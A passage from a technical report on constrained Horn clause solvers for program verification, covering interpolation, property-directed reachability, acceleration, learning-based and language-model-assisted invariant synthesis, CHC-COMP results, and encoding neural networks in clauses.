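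The solver can get a new predicate from this contradiction by computing a *Craig interpolant*. This is a formula that follows from the first part of the path, contradicts the rest, and uses only variables that both parts share. One interpolant here is v ≤ d, which completes the proof. Another, "d ≥ 100 and v ≤ 0", also rules out the false alarm, but it stops being true as soon as the vehicle moves, so the solver has to refine again.

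On this program, the solver soon has to choose a better interpolant. Every reachable state can be reached in at most two passes, because the planner can first pick the speed that brings the vehicle to the right distance and then pick the final speed. An interpolant for the states after two passes must therefore include every state with 0 ≤ v ≤ d ≤ 100 and exclude every state with v > d.

On other programs, the solver can keep choosing poor interpolants forever. *Infinite State Model Checking by Learning Transitive Relations* (Frohn and Giesl, 2025) gives an example with two numbers, x and y, that both start at 0. The program repeatedly adds 1 to both, then at some point switches to subtracting 1 from both. In the subtracting phase, x must never be 0 or less while y is positive. The invariant is x = y. But an interpolant for a run with three additions can be "x = 3 and y = 3", an interpolant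 for a run with four additions can be "x = 4 and y = 4", and no finite number of these covers every run.

Seven solver configurations that use interpolation failed to prove this program safe. All seven succeeded when Frohn and Giesl changed the starting condition to x = y, which allows more runs. They failed again on "x = y and y = 0", which is equivalent to the original condition, so having x = y in the input does not by itself explain the success. Interpolation often solves hard problems quickly, but a small change to the input or the underlying SMT solver can determine whether it succeeds.

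### Blocking bad states backwards

Spacer, the default CHC solver in Z3, searches backwards from the bad states. It stands out for how much it learns from each failed attempt to reach a bad state. Searching backwards isn't better in itself. When Somorjai and colleagues translated linear clauses into programs for another verifier, Theta, it solved more than twice as many problems with a forward translation, which starts from the facts, as with a backward one.

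Its method, *property-directed reachability*, keeps a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Each Fₖ includes every state that the program can reach in at most k passes. F₀ describes the start, and the others initially allow everything. The solver tightens them, beginning with k = 1:

1. Pick a bad state that Fₖ still allows as the target.
2. Look for a state in the formula one level down that leads to the target in one pass.
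3. If there is one, make it the new target and repeat step 2 from its level. A chain that gets back to the start is a failing run.
4. If there is none, exclude the target, along with as many other states as the same reasoning covers.
5. Once Fₖ allows no bad states, check whether its conditions still hold after another pass. If they do, they form an inductive invariant. If not, increase k by 1.

For the braking program, the first target might be d = 1, v = 5. The program can't reach this state from the start in one pass, so the solver excludes it and then generalises to exclude other states too. Most of the method's success depends on this generalisation. The solver could use the fact that the distance is still 100 after the first pass, which excludes every state with d < 100. It could also use the fact that the guard keeps the speed from exceeding the distance, which excludes every state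 with v > d. Both facts hold after one pass, but d ≥ 100 fails on the next, while v ≤ d holds after every pass and completes the proof.

With the faulty guard from the previous section, the solver might pick d = 0, v = 100 as its target. It would then follow the earlier derivation in reverse, from the target back to d = 100, v = 100, and from there back to the start.

Spacer works with sets of states rather than single ones, and computing these sets exactly can be slow. With the faulty guard, the states from which one pass can lead to v > d are exactly those that satisfy "d ≥ 0 and v ≥ 1" or "v > d". To compute this set, the solver has to eliminate the planner's proposal u from the formula. *SMT-based Model Checking for Recursive Programs* (Komuravelli, 2014) introduced a faster step called *model-based projection*, which returns only the part of the answer that contains a state already found.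 For the state d = 100, v = 100, that part could be "d ≥ 0 and v ≥ 1". This is enough here, because any positive first speed leads from the start into that part. *Compositional Verification of Procedural Programs using Horn Clauses over Integers and Arrays* (2015) extends the idea to arrays, where projection takes polynomial time but exact elimination takes exponential time in the worst case.

Spacer keeps two descriptions of each function. The first over-approximates the function's behaviour. For Clamp, the function form of the guard, it might be "if d ≥ 0, the result lies between 0 and d". The second records behaviour the solver has already confirmed, for example that a proposal of 5 at distance 1 gives 0. The solver doesn't need to look inside the function if the first description rules out a failure, and it doesn't need to explore a call again if the second confirms it. Komuravelli proves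 that the algorithm finds a failing run whenever one exists, provided the program and property use decidable theories. This treatment of functions also makes Spacer suitable for non-linear clauses. According to Golem's entry in *CHC-COMP 2023* (2024), its own version of Spacer was the only Golem engine at the time that could handle them.

Property-directed reachability fails when its generalisations stay too narrow, because the solver can keep excluding small groups of bad states without finding the condition that covers them all. A later version, GSpacer, looks for patterns across the exclusions already made, and Frohn and Giesl call it the most powerful model-checking algorithm available in 2025. Property-directed reachability also has difficulty with failures that occur only after very many passes, because the chain back to the start grows by one pass at a time.

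### Failing runs with thousands of steps

*ADCL* (Frohn and Giesl, 2023) shows how long such a chain can get with an example in which x starts at 0 and y at 5,000. Each step adds 1 to x, and once x has reached 5,000, each step also adds 1 to y. The program fails when both equal 10,000. The failing run is regular, but its derivation takes 10,001 resolution steps, each of which combines two clauses.

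Golem's *transition power abstraction* covers such distances by repeatedly doubling the number of steps a relation covers. Its entry in *CHC-COMP 2022* (2022) describes the method as "doubling abstractions using Craig interpolants". The relation T₀ connects each state to itself and to every state one step later. T₁ includes every pair of states connected by two T₀ steps, T₂ every pair connected by two T₁ steps, and so on. Tₙ therefore covers up to 2ⁿ steps, so T₁₄ covers up to 16,384, more than enough for the example.

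These relations are over-approximations because exact ones would become too complicated. At each level, the solver checks whether two Tₙ steps could connect the start to a bad state. If they can't, it uses an interpolant from that check as Tₙ₊₁. If they can, it checks each of the two steps the same way, down to single steps of the program. It then either confirms a failing run or finds a relation that was too loose and tightens it.

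The same relations can prove safety. If following Tₙ with one more step never gives anything outside Tₙ, then Tₙ covers runs of every length. For the braking program, one such relation is "if v ≤ d before, then v ≤ d afterwards". The method still depends on interpolants, and it was among the seven that failed on the program with x and y.

*Acceleration*, which the solver LoAT uses, replaces repeated steps with a formula for any number of them. For the example with x and y at 10,000, it produces two new clauses:

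```
Inv(x, y) ∧ n > 0 ∧ x + n ≤ 5000   →  Inv(x + n, y)
Inv(x, y) ∧ n > 0 ∧ x ≥ 5000       →  Inv(x + n, y + n)
```

The solver uses each clause once, with n = 5,000, and then applies the goal, which shortens the derivation from 10,001 resolution steps to 3. Unlike Golem's relations, the new clauses are exact, so the solver can expand the short derivation into a real run. In *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*, a language model proposes similar shortcuts, and an SMT solver checks them before use.

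Many loops have no such formula in linear arithmetic. If the planner keeps the speed v constant, n passes reduce the distance by n × v, which is a product of two variables. The solver must then skip acceleration for that loop, approximate it, or pass a much harder formula to the SMT solver. The method also may not terminate, and the 2023 version of LoAT could only show that programs were unsafe.

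### Proofs without interpolation

LoAT now also uses repetition to prove safety, using a method Frohn and Giesl published in 2025. The method relies on a program's *diameter*, the smallest number of steps that suffices to reach every reachable state. If no failure occurs within that many steps, the program is safe. The braking program has a diameter of 2. The counter that goes up in twos from 0 has an infinite diameter, because it needs k steps to reach 2k. If the counter could also take the step x′ = x + 2n for any n ≥ 1, it would reach the same values, each in at most one step.

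The solver finds such steps by *recurrence analysis*. It extends a run step by step until part of the run repeats, then computes how much each repetition changes the variables. In the subtracting phase of the program with x and y, each pass lowers both by 1, so after n passes, x′ = x − n and y′ = y − n. Eliminating n leaves x′ < x and x′ − x = y′ − y. The solver adds this relation as a new step and uses it in place of the original loop from then on. It never uses the same new step twice in a row, because one use can already cover any number of passes.

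With a second new step for the adding phase, the longest remaining run is one large step up followed by one large step down. No remaining run reaches a bad state, so the proof is complete, and the solver did not have to guess that x = y.

Adding steps can't make an unsafe program look safe, since it only adds possible runs. It can introduce failures that the real program doesn't have, so LoAT replaces the learned steps with accelerated ones before it reports a failing run. Accelerated steps may leave out some of the program's real runs, but they never add false ones. The method can also run forever. For example, a loop that adds x to y and then 1 to x makes y fall while x is negative and rise once x is positive. LoAT may learn one step for each phase, but neither covers a stretch that crosses between phases, and the solver can keep learning new steps without ever covering all such stretches.

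Frohn and Giesl compared 14 solver configurations on 626 problems with linear clauses and linear integer arithmetic, allowing 300 seconds for each. Seven of them show how the algorithms differ:

| Algorithm | Solver | Proved safe | Found a failing run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence analysis | LoAT | 267 | 119 |
| Property-directed reachability, with global guidance | Z3 (GSpacer) | 287 | 86 |
| Property-directed reachability | Z3 (Spacer) | 236 | 103 |
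| Predicate abstraction | Eldarica | 219 | 79 |
| Transition power abstraction | Golem | 170 | 119 |
| Bounded model checking with acceleration | LoAT | 142 | 130 |
| Bounded model checking | Golem | 34 | 111 |

Plain bounded model checking did surprisingly well on unsafe programs, so most of the failures that any solver found in this collection can't have been very deep. As expected, it proved few programs safe.

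In an invited talk at HCVS in July 2026, Frohn argued for avoiding interpolation to make solvers more robust and predictable. The comparison gives his argument some support, because recurrence analysis solved the most problems overall and GSpacer, which proved the most programs safe, can work without interpolation. But the developers were testing their own method, which at that point handled only linear clauses over integers. Recurrence analysis and GSpacer each proved 16 programs safe that none of the other algorithms could, which is a good reason to run several solvers on the same problem.

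### Nested loops

A loop inside another loop multiplies the number of steps. Suppose a programmer replaced the guard in the braking program with a slower one that repeatedly lowers an excessive proposal by 1 until it no longer exceeds the distance. If the planner proposes a million, one pass of the outer loop contains about a million inner steps. A solver that extends runs step by step would spend nearly all its time inside the guard, although it only needs the fact that the final proposal is no larger than the distance to analyze the outer loop.

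*Cycle summarization* computes such descriptions. Konstantin Britikov, Grigory Fedyukovich and Natasha Sharygina presented it in *CHC-Based Reachability Analysis via Cycle Summarization* (2025), and Sharygina described it in the other invited talk at HCVS in 2026. The solver analyses each cycle in the clauses separately and summarizes the possible effects of going around it. It refines the summaries as needed and uses them both to prove safety and to look for failures. Golem contains a prototype, which its developers call "highly competitive" with other techniques. The *Horn Clauses* page also lists their earlier attempt (2024) to handle programs with several loops using transition power abstraction.

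Like an invariant, a summary can be so loose that it allows failures that can't happen, or so detailed that it is hard to compute. For the slow guard, the solver has to find a summary that keeps the relation between proposal and distance but leaves out the number of inner steps.

### Rewriting the clauses first

Sometimes clauses are hard to solve only because of how they are written. De Angelis and colleagues survey transformations that make them easier without changing the answer. *Specialisation* adapts a relation to how the program uses it. The braking program calls its guard only after the assertion has passed, so the distance is never negative there. A specialised version of Clamp can leave out negative distances, and its summary is just that the result lies between 0 and d.

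*Unfolding* replaces an unknown relation in the body of a clause with the bodies of the clauses that can establish it. *Folding* goes the other way and replaces a group of conditions with a single relation that stands for them. Together they can remove the need for non-linear arithmetic, as an example from Unno and Torii (2016), in *Automating Induction for Solving Horn Clauses*, shows. Two functions multiply x by y through repeated addition. One returns the product, and the other adds x to a running total that starts at a. The claim is that the first result plus a equals the second result:

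```
true                                     →  P(x, 0, 0)
P(x, y − 1, r) ∧ y ≠ 0                   →  P(x, y, x + r)
true                                     →  Q(x, 0, a, a)
Q(x, y − 1, a + x, s) ∧ y ≠ 0            →  Q(x, y, a, s)
P(x, y, r) ∧ Q(x, y, a, s) ∧ r + a ≠ s   →  false
```

A solver that looks for the meaning of P and Q separately needs r = x × y for one and s = x × y + a for the other. Linear arithmetic can express neither. The way out is to define a new relation R(x, y, a, r, s), which holds when P(x, y, r) and Q(x, y, a, s) both hold. Unfolding P and Q gives four combinations, but two of them would need y to be zero and non-zero at once, so they disappear. In the combination where y is non-zero, the remaining conditions on P and Q have the same form as the definition of R, so they fold back into it:

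```
true                                →  R(x, 0, a, 0, a)
R(x, y − 1, a + x, r, s) ∧ y ≠ 0    →  R(x, y, a, x + r, s)
R(x, y, a, r, s) ∧ r + a ≠ s        →  false
```

Now r + a = s is a solution, and it contains no multiplication. De Angelis and colleagues call this kind of merging *predicate pairing*. The array example in the previous section used the same idea. Unno and Torii instead prove the claim by induction on derivations. For each derivation of P, they assume that the claim holds for all shorter derivations of P and show that it then holds for this one. Their method works with any theory the SMT solver supports, including non-linear arithmetic.

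The hard part of folding and unfolding is choosing which relations to merge. A poor choice gives conditions that never match an earlier definition, so the process keeps creating new definitions. Bjørner's slides include the question of when the procedure is certain to stop on unsafe programs, but do not answer it.

### Learning from examples

Another family of solvers separates guessing from checking. A *learner* proposes a meaning for each unknown relation, and an SMT solver checks the proposal against the clauses. If a clause fails, the SMT solver returns concrete values that show why, and the learner guesses again with this extra data. In 2014 Pranav Garg, Christof Löding, P. Madhusudan and Daniel Neider introduced a scheme called *ICE*, named after the implications, counterexamples and examples that the learner receives. For the braking program, with states written as (d, v), these could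 be:

| Kind | Comes from | Instance | What the learner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive example | a fact | (100, 0) | include it |
| Negative example | a goal | (1, 5) | exclude it |
| Implication | a rule | (50, 10) → (40, 20) | include the second state if it includes the first |

Suppose the learner begins with d ≥ 0. Clause (3) fails at (1, 5), because the next move would take the vehicle past the obstacle, so (1, 5) becomes a negative example. The learner might next try v ≤ 4, which allows (100, 0) and excludes (1, 5). Clause (2) then fails, because the planner can propose 50 at the start, which leads from (100, 0) to (100, 50). Since (100, 0) must be included, (100, 50) must be too. If the learner tries d ≥ 2 next, clause (3) fails at (2, 3). The condition v ≤ d fits all four states and satisfies all three clauses.

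The learner found v ≤ d only because it could compare the two variables with each other. A learner that could compare a variable only with a constant would have to list the permitted speeds for each distance.

Implications are necessary because the SMT solver checks only one pass at a time. Suppose the learner proposes "v ≤ d and v ≤ 10". Clause (2) fails because (50, 10) can lead to (40, 20). The learner could repair this by adding (40, 20) or removing (50, 10), but the right choice depends on whether the program ever reaches (50, 10), which checking one pass doesn't show. A scheme with only positive and negative examples would have to label one of the states without this information. ICE gives the learner the pair instead, so the learner can choose either repair.

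If the program is unsafe, the examples eventually contradict each other. With the faulty guard, (100, 0) is positive and implies (100, 100), which implies (0, 100), but (0, 100) is negative. No proposal can satisfy all of these examples, and the chain from (100, 0) to (0, 100) is the failing run.

*Horn-ICE* extends the scheme to non-linear clauses by allowing an implication to have several premises. In the version of the braking program with a separate Clamp function, the learner might accept both the state (50, 10) and the claim that Clamp returns 60 for a proposal of 60 at distance 40. Together these imply the bad state (40, 60), so the learner has to reject at least one of them. Further examples show that the mistake is in Clamp.

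Solvers differ in how they make their guesses. *Constrained Horn Clauses (CHC)* (Gurfinkel, 2018) lists one that uses machine learning to guess predicates from sampled data and a decision tree to combine them. FreqHorn instead builds a grammar of possible formulas for each unknown relation and tests candidates from it. Fedyukovich explains in *Proceedings of the 12th Workshop on Horn Clauses for Verification and Synthesis* (De Angelis and Frohn, 2025) that the grammar can come from the text of the clauses, from data or from proofs about short runs. The text alone would be enough for the braking program, because clause (3) contains d − v ≤ −1, whose negation is v ≤ d.

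A bad guess wastes time but can't make an unsafe program look safe, as long as the SMT solver checks the guess correctly. The learner can therefore be a decision tree, a neural network or anything else. But examples reveal little about what happens far beyond them. In the program that fails after 10,000 steps, a learner that receives one implication per step may need thousands of implications before the contradiction appears, while acceleration needs two new clauses.

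## How many problems do solvers settle, and do language models help?

Solver developers compare their tools at CHC-COMP, a yearly competition on a public collection of clause sets. Eldarica "comfortably won" the 2026 overall ranking, according to preliminary results that the organisers, Bajczi and Britikov (2026), announced in May and presented at HCVS on 25 July. Eight solvers competed, Spacer ran outside the ranking, and the event used about a year and a half of processor time. The call for entries, also by Bajczi and Britikov (2026), kept the previous year's tasks and tracks, so the 2025 results are still a good guide to which kinds of clauses are hard.

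### Results by track

In 2025 each solver had 1,800 seconds per task, on a machine with eight cores and 30 GB of memory. The table shows the solver that settled the most tasks in each track. The safe and unsafe counts come from CHC-COMP (2025), and the number of tasks comes from *2025 Extended Report* (Ernst, Morales and Bajczi, 2025).

| Clauses over | Tasks | Best solver | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Settled |
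|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers, linear clauses | 1,312 | Golem | 762 | 410 | 89% |
| Integers, non-linear clauses | 1,266 | Golem | 734 | 429 | 92% |
| Integers and arrays, linear clauses | 139 | Eldarica | 53 | 18 | 51% |
| Integers and arrays, non-linear clauses | 1,728 | Eldarica | 1,022 | 678 | 98% |
| Integers and data types | 1,045 | ChocoCatalia | 297 | 146 | 42% |
| Integers, data types and arrays | 3,585 | Eldarica | 1,981 | 1,000 | 83% |
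| Bit vectors | 559 | Eldarica | 117 | 151 | 48% |
| Real numbers, linear clauses | 274 | Golem | 203 | 29 | 85% |

The table swaps the sizes that Ernst and colleagues list for the two data-type tracks, because they give 1,045 tasks for the track with arrays, where Eldarica settled 2,981. The running times also fit the swap. If the track without arrays has 1,045 tasks, ChocoCatalia left about 600 of them unsolved, and 600 timeouts would take roughly its total of 1.04 million seconds.

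A high percentage of settled tasks can mean that the tasks were easy. In the larger track with integers and arrays, Eldarica averaged 35 seconds of processor time per task. In the bit-vector track, it averaged 714 seconds and still left more than half the tasks unsettled.

*Bit vectors* are integers with a fixed number of bits, like those in a processor, so this track is closer to real control code than the tracks with unlimited integers. In a talk listed by HCVS, Omer Rappoport, Orna Grumberg and Yakir Vizel explained that solvers that reason about the bits directly often generalise poorly on such clauses, while translating them into integer arithmetic produces constraints that take a lot of computation to process. Their prototype, Mosaic, divides the clauses between the two theories and passes information between them.

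The best solver also depends on whether someone needs to prove programs safe or find unsafe ones. In the track with integers and linear clauses, Theta proved 114 programs safe, fewer than any other entrant, but found 376 unsafe, more than Eldarica's 354.

### What the scores leave out

Nobody entered Spacer, Z3's default Horn-clause solver, in 2025, so the table has no results for it. For 2026, *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* reports 220 integer tasks with linear clauses and 64 with non-linear clauses that Spacer did not solve. If the tracks kept their 2025 sizes, Spacer solved about 83% of the linear tasks and 95% of the non-linear ones. The non-linear figure is higher than Golem's 92% in 2025.

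The 2025 counts also omit tasks on which solvers contradicted each other. CHC-COMP acknowledges that, as a result, some solvers lose points for correct answers and others avoid penalties for wrong ones. In 2026, about 20 tasks still had as many "safe" answers as "unsafe" ones, and at least one solver must be wrong on each.

The tasks have accumulated over the years and are not a representative sample of software. Ernst and colleagues call them fairly diverse, but add that they lack established correct answers and that it is unclear which ones are interesting. The tracks group tasks by mathematical theory, and none is reserved for control or vehicle software. Golem's 89% is therefore not the probability that it would settle the clauses from a new autopilot. The source of the tasks can also change the solvers' ranking, as Aaron Bembenek and Toby Murray found when they generated bit-vector clauses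 from compiled programs.

There is no track for floating-point numbers either. The real-number track uses exact arithmetic, while neural networks and much control code use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of nearly every operation.

### Guess and check

A solver can run for half an hour without finding an invariant that a programmer would see by reading the loop, and that a language model might also find. Several recent tools therefore use *guess-and-check*, in which a language model replaces the learner in the ICE scheme and an SMT solver checks each invariant it proposes. For the braking program, a language model could propose v ≤ d from the guard, and the SMT solver would confirm it with three quick checks.

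As with other learners, a language model's wrong guess at the invariant can't make an unsafe program pass. But if the model also wrote the clauses or the requirement, a mistake there could lead to a valid proof about the wrong program or requirement.

The check is necessary because language models make many mistakes on this task. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) tested several language models on 210 small problems, allowing up to 50 attempts at each. GPT-4o found a correct invariant for 40% of the problems without instructions and 49% with them. Adding solved examples to the instructions raised the best result to 78%. When asked for each of the three conditions separately, GPT-4o succeeded on 45% of problems for the starting condition and 40% for the final one, but only 15% for preservation by the loop, which is the condition that d ≥ 0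 fails in the braking program.

Repairs succeeded less often, at most 16% of the time, when the researchers returned failed invariants with the reason for the failure or the values that caused it. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so newer ones may do better. But the problems all came from a set of 429, out of an original 940, for which earlier work had found a correct invariant. The success rate on the full collection would probably be lower.

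### Better feedback and smaller guesses

The form of the feedback may explain some of these failed repairs. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) check the language model's reasoning as well as its answer. In one of their examples, a loop runs *m* times, with a counter *j* that starts at 1. Each pass adds 1 to the variable *a* or subtracts 1 from it, and the program must end with *a* between −*m* and *m*. The language model proposed that *a* always lies between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1, which is true and useful, but it omitted the condition *j* ≤ *m* + 1.

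When the researchers told the language model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the useful one with the requirement itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m, which isn't inductive. Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model for a written proof. A second language-model request translates the proof's steps into logical implications, and an SMT solver checks each one. In this case, the proof inferred "j equals m + 1" from "j is greater than m", which doesn't follow. LORIS reported this step to the model, which added the missing bound.

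With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs in at least one of five runs, and 93.1% of all runs succeeded. For 140 of the solved programs, the first guess failed in all five runs, and LORIS succeeded only after feedback. Two earlier tools, LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, solved 414 and 409 programs with the same language model and limits on time and text. A successful LORIS run cost about 4 cents. LORIS used more text than either earlier tool, and with the weaker GPT-4o-mini its average success rate was slightly lower than Clause2Inv's.

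Another approach, used in *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is to build an invariant from a sequence of smaller conditions, each of which may rely on those already accepted. In the braking program, d ≥ 0 fails by itself but passes once v ≤ d is accepted, because the next move then can't make the distance negative. The language model supplies simple comparisons, and a search procedure combines them into candidate conditions. If that fails, a decision-tree learner from the ICE family looks for the missing condition.

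With DeepSeek V3.2, LimICE solved 349 of 367 linear-arithmetic tasks, while the language model alone solved 195. LimICE still solved 326 with a small model of 7 billion parameters, so much of its success comes from the search and the fallback. The way it combines suggestions also matters. Fan and colleagues gave identical suggestions to LimICE's search and to Clause2Inv's, which has to assemble the whole invariant at once. On the 50 non-linear tasks, LimICE's search solved 46 on average and Clause2Inv's solved 36.

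Neither study included a CHC solver in its comparison. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does include one, on 54 tasks from the competition's repository. Each task contains a loop whose behavior changes between phases, for example one that raises y until x reaches 5,000 and then lowers y. The paper's tool, CLOVER, prompts a language model for a separate condition for each branch of the loop. When a check fails, CLOVER identifies the branch responsible and usually replaces only that branch's condition. In one four-branch program, the first set of conditions had every boundary between phases right but the equation wrong in three branches. CLOVER corrected those three equations and kept the fourth, adding only x ≥ 0 to that branch's condition.

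| Tool | Uses a language model | Multiphase tasks solved, of 54 | Linear tasks solved, of 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | yes | 35 | 311 |
| PAL2Inv | yes | 29 | 227 |
| LaM4Inv | yes | 25 | 311 |
| ImplCheck | no | 22 | 284 |
| Eldarica | no | 20 | 245 |
| Clause2Inv | yes | 20 | 307 |
| UAutomizer | no | 19 | 292 |
| LORIS | yes | 18 | 287 |

All the tools had 600 seconds per task, and those with a language model used GPT-5.1. LORIS had solved 97% of its own test programs but solved only a third of the multiphase tasks. Its feedback can identify a wrong step but doesn't include suggestions to split the invariant into cases. On the linear tasks, the conventional verifier UAutomizer beat two of the language-model tools. The comparison is slightly unfair to UAutomizer, because Wang and colleagues didn't count a correct verdict as a solution unless they could also extract a valid invariant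 from its output.

CLOVER also failed on many loops that use the remainder of a division to return to an earlier phase. These loops take the same branch repeatedly with different values, so one simple condition per branch is rarely enough.

### Shortcuts to a failing run

Invariants can only prove programs safe. HornCraft, the tool presented in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving* in October 2026, also uses a language model to find failing runs. One of its examples is a competition task with a loop of the kind just described:

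```
p := 0;  i := 0;  x := 0
repeat forever:
    assert not (p = 0 and i = x and i > 0)
    if p < 500: x := x + 2
    p := (p + 1) mod 1000
    i := i + 1
```

During the first 500 passes, x rises to 1,000, then stays there for the next 500 while i catches up. After 1,000 passes, p is back at 0, i and x both equal 1,000, and the assertion fails. A solver that goes one pass at a time has to work through all 1,000 to reach the failure.

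HornCraft asks the language model for a formula that describes many passes at once. It starts with a formula for two passes of the first phase:

```
0 ≤ p ≤ 498  ∧  p′ = p + 2  ∧  i′ = i + 2  ∧  x′ = x + 4
```

To accept this shortcut, HornCraft must verify that two real passes connect every such pair of states. That would normally mean proving that a suitable intermediate state exists for every pair, and formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists" can be slow to check. The language model therefore also supplies a *witness*, a formula for the intermediate state, which here is (p + 1, i + 1, x + 2). The SMT solver then only has to check one pass from the start to the witness and one from the witness to the end. If the language model had written 499 instead of 498, the solver would have rejected the shortcut with p = 499 as the counterexample, because the second pass would begin at p = 500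 and leave x unchanged.

HornCraft can build longer shortcuts from shorter ones. Two shortcuts of two passes give one of four passes, with a single witness in the middle, and further doubling leads to 256. Shortcuts of 256, 128, 64, 32, 16 and 4 passes then combine into one of 500. After the same procedure for the second phase, the failing run has only two steps:

```
(p, i, x) = (0, 0, 0)  →  (500, 500, 1000)  →  (0, 1000, 1000)
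```

Golem's transition power abstraction also works by doubling, but its relations may include impossible runs, so Golem must check a suspected failure in detail. HornCraft's shortcuts never include impossible runs, though they may leave out possible ones, so any failure found with them is real. HornCraft can expand that failure into the original steps. The method also works for non-linear clauses, where a shortcut may start from several states at once. HornCraft limits the number of starting states by recording individual states it has already shown to be reachable.

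HornCraft begins each task by running Spacer for 10 seconds. At each turn, the language model then chooses whether to propose conditions, shortcuts or reachable states, or to run Spacer again with everything confirmed so far. HornCraft looks for a safety proof by prompting the model for simple conditions and using the Houdini algorithm to remove those that aren't inductive.

### What HornCraft added

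The test began with the 284 integer tasks that Spacer had left open in the 2026 competition. A newer version of Spacer then got 30 minutes for each, which removed 20 tasks that it solved and 4 on which it crashed. HornCraft settled 228 of the remaining 260 within the same time limit, using the language model gpt-5.6-sol. A second run without the shortcuts shows where they helped:

| Tasks | Version | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Settled |
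|---|---|---|---|---|
| 202 with linear clauses | full | 148 | 38 | 186 |
| | without shortcuts | 146 | 17 | 163 |
| 58 with non-linear clauses | full | 38 | 4 | 42 |
| | without shortcuts | 34 | 5 | 39 |

The shortcuts more than doubled the number of unsafe programs found among the tasks with linear clauses. They made no clear difference to the tasks with non-linear clauses, where HornCraft settled 202 of the 260 without them. Each version ran only once, so a difference of a few tasks could be chance.

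Other solvers can settle some of the tasks that Spacer can't. In the competition, LoAT had settled 150 of the 202 tasks with linear clauses, without a language model. Of the 32 that HornCraft's evaluation lists as known to be unsafe, Golem had settled all but 6. HornCraft settled all 32, but solvers designed for long failing runs could already do most of what the shortcuts added.

HornCraft's clearest advance is on the 40 tasks that had no known verdict, of which it proved 19 safe and 7 unsafe. That is about 1% of all the integer tasks in the competition, but existing methods had been least successful on these tasks. HornCraft also showed that one task was mislabeled. The competition had listed it as safe solely on the basis of LoAT's result, but HornCraft produced a failing run that passed a second check.

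In a separate test, HornCraft solved puzzles of increasing size that the researcher had written as clauses. For the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, Spacer solved up to 4 disks, HornCraft without shortcuts up to 12, and the full version up to 20, the largest size tested. In one encoding, the proof for 20 disks used 82 clause applications to represent more than 2 million original ones. For Tarai, a function that calls itself several times, the shortcuts made no difference, and saved states alone compressed 560 trillion clause applications into 3,478.

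HornCraft uses far more text than the invariant tools. The median task with linear clauses used about 97,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 4,500 of output. With non-linear clauses, the median input was 1.94 million tokens, although about 96% of all input was text the provider had already processed and stored. The median solved task took under two minutes with linear clauses and over six with non-linear clauses. Most of that time was spent communicating with the language model and waiting for its answers.

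### Memorised tasks and unequal budgets

The competition's tasks are public and have changed little from year to year, so a language model may have seen them, or invariants published for them, during training. A memorised invariant has to pass the same checks as a new one, so memorisation wouldn't invalidate a proof, but it would make the success rate a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar programs. Neither HornCraft nor LimICE lists this possibility among its stated limitations.

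LimICE's results allow a rough test of whether the language model relies on memorised answers. Fan and colleagues rewrote 54 competition tasks by hand into equivalent programs, which makes such answers harder to use. DeepSeek alone solved 8 of these, or 15%, compared with 53% of a widely used older set. This drop doesn't show that DeepSeek had relied on memory, because the decision-tree learner, which starts with no memorised programs, fell even further, from 96% to 15%. The rewritten tasks are evidently harder. The full version of LimICE still solved 37 of the rewritten tasks.

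HornCraft's 40 tasks with no published competition verdict are better evidence, since a language model had no such verdict to reproduce. Its puzzles are weaker evidence because, although the clauses were partly new, textbooks explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, and that solution may well be in a language model's training data.

The choice of tasks also favours the new tools. HornCraft's main test contains only tasks on which Spacer failed, so Spacer scores zero by construction. The paper says the test doesn't support an overall ranking. Li and colleagues report 445 of 460 programs solved, but this counts any program solved at least once in five runs, so their 93.1% success rate is a better estimate of what one run achieves. They also added harder tasks because the older ones had become too easy to separate the tools. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv had already solved 309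 and 312 of the 316 tasks in their own collection.

Tools with equal time limits can use different amounts of computing power. HornCraft's 30 minutes include waiting for the language model, but the limit doesn't measure how much of the provider's hardware the model uses. The competition's limit also appears to count processor time summed over all cores. In 2025, LoAT left 280 tasks with linear clauses open, but its whole run took only about 130,000 seconds of wall-clock time, or at most 464 seconds per open task. A conventional solver that uses four cores may therefore get less than 8 minutes where HornCraft gets 30. A fairer test would give each side the same amount of money per task and let the conventional side run several solvers.

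The programs are also small. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are generally simpler than real software, and every program in Li and colleagues' main test has a single function with a single loop. SeaHorn checked 160,000 lines of the mnav autopilot without a language model, but only for array bounds.

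## How can a neural network be represented in the clauses?

Because of its guard, the braking program is safe with every planner, and its clauses contain nothing about the network inside. Without the guard, safety depends on what the network computes, and the clauses have to describe it somehow. There are four main options:

| Description of the network | What "satisfiable" proves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
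| Any output, followed by a guard | The program is safe with any network | The guard has to catch every dangerous output |
| Exact encoding | The program is safe with this network | Each extra unit can double the number of cases |
| Contract | The program is safe with any network that meets the contract | A second tool has to prove the contract |
| Extracted rules | The program is safe if the network behaves as the rules describe | Someone has to show that the rules match the network |

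### Any output, with a guard

If the clauses allow the network to produce any output, the network's size does not affect the solver. But the guard must then detect dangerous outputs using information the program can rely on. In the braking program, that information is the true distance d.

Suppose a second network estimates d from a camera image, and the guard compares the planner's proposal with this estimate. If the obstacle is 30 units away and the estimate is 40, the guard accepts a speed of 40 and the vehicle passes the obstacle. Clauses that allow any estimate are therefore unsatisfiable. Proving this program safe requires adding some fact about the second network to the clauses.

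### An exact encoding

A typical unit in a network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a number z, and applies a simple function to z. A very common choice is max(0, z), which engineers call ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Its output y has two linear cases:

```
(z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0)  ∨  (z ≥ 0 ∧ y = z)
```

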